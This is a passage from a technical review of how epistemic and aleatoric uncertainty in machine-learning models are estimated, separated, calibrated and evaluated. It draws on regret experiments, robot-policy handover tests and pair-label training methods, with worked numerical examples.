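On seven DCIC datasets, selecting by this perfect score, the true regret, was little or no better than random selection. When each new label consisted of all the annotators' answers, average accuracy was between 2.8% lower and 1.4% higher than with random selection. When each new label was only the majority answer, the true regret did worse than random selection in every run on six of the seven datasets, by up to 7.4%. Standard scores from the same network, such as entropy, did better than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

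This is possible because the value of a label depends on how much it improves predictions on other inputs. Majority labels may also be a problem. If annotators disagree about an image and the network is confident, its regret is high, but training on a single label would make it confident again.

The results were better on APPA-REAL. With all the age guesses as labels, selecting by the true regret beat random selection for all fourteen methods, although for ten of them the method's own epistemic or total score did even better. With one age per face, the true regret beat the method's own epistemic score for ten of the fourteen. Training broke down for the Laplace approximation in this setting, and the average error rose to 26.9 years, compared with 7.3 for random selection.

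Active learning results are also weak evidence of how well a score identifies regret. On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing which examples to label for the same network. Under log loss, good active learning results had a correlation of 0.76 with low average regret in the retrained networks, but only 0.17 with how well an epistemic score ranked inputs by that regret.

### A test that a simple count can pass

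Another way to measure avoidable error is to compare a robot's control policy with a stronger one. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, studied a model that learns from demonstrations of household tasks and controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. Researchers want the model's epistemic uncertainty to show when it needs help or more demonstrations.

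An established evaluation on ten of these tasks measures how strongly a policy's average uncertainty on each task goes with failure. Keller and colleagues added a reference score that depends only on the number n of demonstrations of the task in the training data, 1/(1 + n). They also measured the success gained by handing the most uncertain starting situations to the stronger policy, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the best choice in hindsight:

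| Score | Correlation with failure across tasks | Gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Gaussian-process variance, combined inputs | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian-process variance, action output | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The differences between these scores are small compared with the variation over three seeds, so the count did about as well as the epistemic scores, not clearly better. It can't replace them in practice, because it requires task labels and provides no information about a new task or a changed scene. But its result shows that a score can do well on this evaluation just by recognising which tasks the training data covered. Before the robot received any extra demonstrations, seven of the ten tasks had none. The policy almost always failed at those seven and succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts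 at the other three.

The scores were much less useful for choosing between situations within a task. After ten rounds of additional demonstrations, the best score gave a gain of 0.11, while the count gives none by construction. The gains were small partly because about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from repeated attempts at the same starting situation, which no score could predict. Even ranking situations by the difference between the two policies in one earlier attempt gave a gain of only 0.27.

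Keller and colleagues therefore created clearer differences within tasks by changing the camera images, the instructions or the robot's reported position. In these tests, the Gaussian-process variance of the action output was a better basis than policy disagreement for selecting which situations to hand over to the stronger policy. That policy had trained on the same kinds of changes, so it had a real advantage in those situations.

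### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should specify the predictive task first and reason about uncertainty from there. Regret fits this approach because defining it requires only a loss function, which can measure the actual consequences of a decision.

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Leaving a sick patient untreated costs 100 units, and treating a healthy one costs 5, so treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 4.8%. Two equally plausible networks assess two patients:

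| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of disease | 0.30 and 0.90 | 0.01 and 0.09 |
| Mutual information | 0.30 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Zero-one epistemic uncertainty | 0.20 | 0 |
| Expected regret of the doctor's decision | 0 | 2.0 units |

Both standard measures rank patient A higher, but the doctor should treat patient A whichever network is right, so knowing which is right would not change the decision. For patient B, the average probability is 5%, which just favours treatment. If the true probability is 1%, treating has an expected loss of 4.95 units and not treating has an expected loss of 1, so the regret is 3.95. If it is 9%, treating is the right choice and the regret is zero. A test that revealed which network is right would therefore reduce the expected loss by about 2 units for patient B and by nothing for patient A.

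Developers often don't know what decisions people will make with a model, so the system can store the individual predictions instead of a single epistemic score. Each user can then calculate the expected regret with their own loss function, though the result is only as good as the predictions.

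## Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty and calibrating the result

A user who computes expected regret from a model's stored predictions treats epistemic uncertainty as a quantity. This makes sense only if the epistemic estimate contains information that the aleatoric estimate does not, and if its size matches something measurable.

### Correlated estimates

Mucsányi and colleagues checked the first condition for twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions. They used the entropy decomposition to give every ImageNet validation image an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate, then compared how the two estimates ranked the images. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. A correlation of 0.99 means that both estimates put the images in almost the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the methods.

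The formulas produce some of this correlation. With two classes and a small logit variance v, mutual information is about ½ p(1 − p) v nats. If v is 0.1 for every image, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 to 0.06 nats and the mutual information from 0.0125 to 0.0045 to 0.0005. The two estimates rank the images identically because both fall as p moves away from 0.5.

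Even perfect estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty might be correlated, because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images and networks therefore learn less about them. To see how much correlation is unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis score and the uncertainty of an ordinary network. They therefore blame the decomposition formulas for the correlations above 0.78.

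The limit of 0.45 may be too low, because it comes from estimated epistemic uncertainty, and errors in an estimate usually weaken its correlations. Paplhám and colleagues instead compared true aleatoric uncertainty with regret, using human labels for both. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation was 0.87, as mentioned earlier, so correlated estimates may be accurate there. On the eight DCIC datasets, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.68 for networks trained on one label per image, so no single level of correlation is right for every dataset. Toure and Stephens report a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates must be correlated. De Jong and colleagues propose a different criterion, orthogonality, which no current method fully meets.

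A low correlation between the two estimates doesn't show that a method is good, either. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's estimates had a correlation of 0.999, yet it ranked its own predictions by log-loss regret better than any other method. The natural posterior network's estimates had a correlation of −0.63, and its epistemic estimate ranked images worse than chance.

Adding label noise is a more direct test, because it should raise only the aleatoric estimate. When Toure and Stephens trained the whole Bayesian network, their weighted measure reacted less to added noise than mutual information did. Both measures got substantially worse with transfer learning, which starts from a pretrained network.

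### The Pareto gap

Another way to judge a decomposition is by what a user can do with two estimates that they could not do with one. Suppose a model can decline to answer some inputs, and both its average risk and its average regret on the rest must stay below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the model can answer the most inputs by accepting those for which

(1 − λ) · A + λ · E ≤ τ

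where A is the true aleatoric uncertainty, E is the regret, and λ is between ½ and 1. The values of λ and the threshold τ depend on the limits. With λ = ½ the rule ranks inputs by risk, and with λ = 1 it ranks them by regret.

The two cat-and-dog images from the previous section show why one score may not be enough. The ambiguous image has A = 0.69 and E = 0, while the clear cat photograph has A = 0 and E = 0.60. The rule declines the ambiguous image first if λ is below 0.54 and the cat photograph first if λ is above 0.54.

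The Pareto gap measures how far a method, allowed any weighting of its two estimates, falls short of the best achievable combinations of coverage, risk and regret. A gap of 0 is optimal, and a gap of 1 is no better than a random order. The calculation chooses the weights using the test images, so it overstates how well the methods perform.

On most of the datasets, risk and regret rank the images so similarly that one good score is nearly enough, and we can't tell from these datasets whether a second estimate helps. The two rankings clearly differ on two DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. For the median method, using both estimates instead of the better single score narrowed the gap by only 4% on Pig (leaving 0.40) and 9% on Treeversity#6 (leaving 0.28). Two datasets are not much evidence, but current methods gained little from separate estimates on either.

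### Reducible error in the aleatoric estimate

One reason the estimates separate poorly is that some of the model's own error ends up in the aleatoric part. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, start from the standard decomposition of squared error:

expected error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the prediction

The expectation is over training sets and random seeds. Bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true mean. A better model or more data could reduce bias and variance, so Jiménez and colleagues count both as epistemic.

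In one experiment, models were retrained on many datasets from a synthetic process whose true curve and noise are known. The curve oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept a deep ensemble from fitting the oscillations. Its networks made similar errors there, so its epistemic estimate stayed low, while its aleatoric estimate was far above the true noise.

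This happens because each network predicts a variance as well as a mean, and learns the variance from its own errors. If the noise variance is σ² and the predicted mean is wrong by b, the best-fitting variance is σ² + b². Suppose the noise variance is 0.01 and every network is wrong by the same 0.8. The ensemble's aleatoric uncertainty is then 0.65 and its epistemic uncertainty is 0. A better model could remove 0.64 of the 0.65, but a team that trusted the split might give up on improving the model.

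Jiménez and colleagues also found that existing methods capture only part of the variance. The full variance has two parts:

variance = average variance between seeds on one dataset + variance between datasets of the seed-averaged prediction

An ensemble trained on a single dataset measures only the first part. For example, ordinary linear regression usually has one best fit regardless of the seed, so an ensemble of linear regressions would show no epistemic uncertainty even when trained on very few examples. Retraining on fresh datasets with new seeds, as in the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, captures both parts but still misses the bias.

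Researchers can measure all three terms this way only with a process they fully understand and can sample repeatedly. Such a test can help a developer choose a method for similar problems, but it cannot show that the method's uncertainty estimates are the right size on real data.

### What one label per input can show

Calibration could give the numbers a meaning on real data. An ordinary forecast is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the inputs with a 70% forecast turn out positive. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why this does not test epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model reads a large group of X-rays and gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast. If every scan is truly ambiguous, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the scans clearly show that a cast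 is needed and the other half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart, the uncertainty is epistemic. With one label per scan, about half the labels are positive in both cases, so the calibration test can't distinguish them.

*Can we trust our models?* proposes a stricter kind of calibration that still needs only one label per input. Among inputs with the same second-order distribution, the share of positive labels must equal the distribution's mean. If the mean is 0.8, the share must be 80% whether the spread is narrow or wide. This test can reveal problems such as a share of only 60% when the spread is wide.

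But the criterion does not test whether the spread is the right size, as the paper suggests it does. The paper restates it as a requirement that the average squared distance between the candidate predictions φ and the observed share r equal the reported variance. For any distribution with mean m,

average of (φ − r)² = variance of φ + (m − r)²

The requirement therefore holds exactly when m = r, regardless of the variance. A model that met the requirement would still meet it if all its spreads were halved and its means stayed the same.

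Other tests use the set of all weighted averages of an ensemble's predictions. Ideally, the true distribution lies inside this set for every input. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) tests whether some fixed weighted average of the networks' predictions is calibrated. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, let the weights vary with the input, since one network may be better on daytime photographs and another on nighttime ones.

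Their test first trains a small network on separate data to choose the weights. It then measures the calibration error of the resulting average on test data. To estimate how much error chance alone would produce, it repeatedly draws artificial labels from the averaged predictions and measures the error again. If the real error is larger than 95% of the artificial ones, the test rejects the set.

Jürgens and colleagues tried this on deep ensembles and dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test rejected more often on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and the dropout networks were less well calibrated than the ensembles. The results depended heavily on the measure of calibration error, so a single pass or rejection is weak evidence.

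A set of predictions can also pass while being far from the truth. Suppose two networks predict 0.4 and 0.6 for every X-ray in the group, and their average of 0.5 is calibrated. The set then passes even if the true probability for each scan is 0 or 1. A wide enough set always passes. Adding another network can widen the set but never narrow it, and *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) notes the resulting paradox that more evidence can increase the reported uncertainty. These one-label tests can give a developer reason to reject a model's uncertainty estimates, but not to use them in a cost calculation.

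### What a second label adds

Now suppose two doctors independently label each X-ray. They will disagree on about half of the scans if every scan is truly ambiguous, and on none if every scan is clear-cut.

The same comparison works between these extremes. Let p be the true probability of a positive label for a scan, and m its average over the group. Both labels are positive with probability p², so

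share of scans with two positive labels = m² + variance of p

Suppose among 1,000 scans with a prediction of 50%, both doctors recommend a cast for 350, neither does for 350, and they disagree about 300. The variance of p is then 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. For the Brier score, the disagreement rate of 0.30 is the average aleatoric uncertainty, and twice the variance, 0.20, is the average regret. They add up to the total of 0.50.

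Two labels can also reveal the bias that an ensemble misses. If the model predicts q, and y₁ and y₂ are independent labels coded as 0 or 1, then

average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) = (p − q)²

In the earlier example, five networks all predict 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5. The four possible pairs of labels are equally likely and give products of 0.01, −0.09, −0.09 and 0.81. Their average is 0.16, which equals the squared error, 0.4². One pair gives a very noisy estimate, but with 1,000 such inputs the standard error of the average would be about 0.012.

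### Training a model to predict pairs

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use pairs of labels to train a network that estimates its own squared error. The network predicts the first label, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If it already knows the true probabilities, the first label doesn't help. If the first label changes its prediction, it was missing something. The estimated variance for class y is

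p(y) · [p(y again | first label is y) − p(y)]

For the group of X-rays above, the network should assign a cast a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.7 when given one recommendation for a cast. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, as before. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared error among inputs that the network treats alike.

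They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, using half the images for training and validation and half for evaluation. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the central pixels. The table compares the predicted variance with the true squared error, both summed over classes:

| Method | Predicted | True | Predicted, harder version | True, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
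| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction with Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error was almost four times its estimate on the original images and more than ten times on the harder version. Its estimate did not change as the task got harder. The pair-prediction estimates were much closer to the actual error, and those networks were about as accurate as the ensemble.

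The variance also gives a range for the true probability. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the variance is V, at least 95% of the inputs with that prediction have a true probability within √(V/0.05) of the predicted probability. This margin is a useful 0.045 for V = 0.0001, but for V = 0.10 it is 1.4, which excludes no value between 0 and 1.

Johnson and colleagues apply the same idea to text. Suppose a language model gives a true-sounding answer a probability of 0.02. If the probability stays at 0.02 after the model is shown an expert giving that answer, it is low only because there are many good answers. If it rises to 0.2, the model was missing information. They define confidence as the original probability divided by the new one, which gives 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For a calibrated model, the share of answers that an expert would never give is at most one minus the average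 confidence. A small model trained on statements about the digits of π usually stayed within this limit, although some of its confidence values exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

With two independent labels per input, a team can therefore estimate how much a better model could reduce the Brier score, and set thresholds that limit the rate of false answers. Training and checking a model that makes these estimates requires many inputs labeled this way. The estimates apply to groups of inputs, not single ones, and only while new inputs come from the same source. They don't justify using the epistemic uncertainty score to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

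### More than two labels

Ahdritz and colleagues define the full version of this requirement, higher-order calibration. It requires that, across all inputs for which a model outputs the same second-order distribution, the true label distributions follow that second-order distribution. The model's aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs, and its mutual information equals the average divergence of the true label distributions from their mean.

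A model can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking inputs if it gives every input the same output, one that correctly describes the dataset as a whole.

With k labels per input, a developer can check an approximation that approaches full higher-order calibration at a rate of 1/√k. Ahdritz and colleagues also give a number of inputs that is enough to learn the distribution for one group. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, it is:

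| Classes | Labels per input | Inputs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 2 | about 8,200 |
| 10 | 10 | about 12.8 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer inputs may be enough in practice. Ahdritz and colleagues took a network trained on one label per image and sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by its predicted class and confidence. They learned each group's distribution from half the images and tested it on the other half. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people still recognised easily.

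The number of labels a team needs per input depends on the decision. Two are enough to split the Brier score into epistemic and aleatoric parts, but not the error rate. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for every input in two groups. In the first group, the true probability is 0.4 for half the inputs and 0.8 for the rest. In the second, it is 0.5 for 80% of the inputs and 1 for the rest. The true probabilities have a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04 in both groups, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in each. But the model chooses the less likely class for half of the first group, which gives an average zero-one regret of 0.1, while its regret in the second group is zero.

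If a wrong label costs €1,000, a consultation that reveals the true probabilities is worth €100 per input in the first group and nothing in the second. With three labels per input, the groups start to look different. Exactly two of the three labels are positive for 33.6% of inputs in the first group and 30% in the second.

In some tasks, each input can have only one label. A patient's health outcome happens only once, for example, though several doctors can read the same X-ray. At the other extreme, a developer training a small model to imitate a large one can draw as many labels from the large model as needed. The epistemic estimate then measures how far the small model is from the large one and excludes the large model's own errors.
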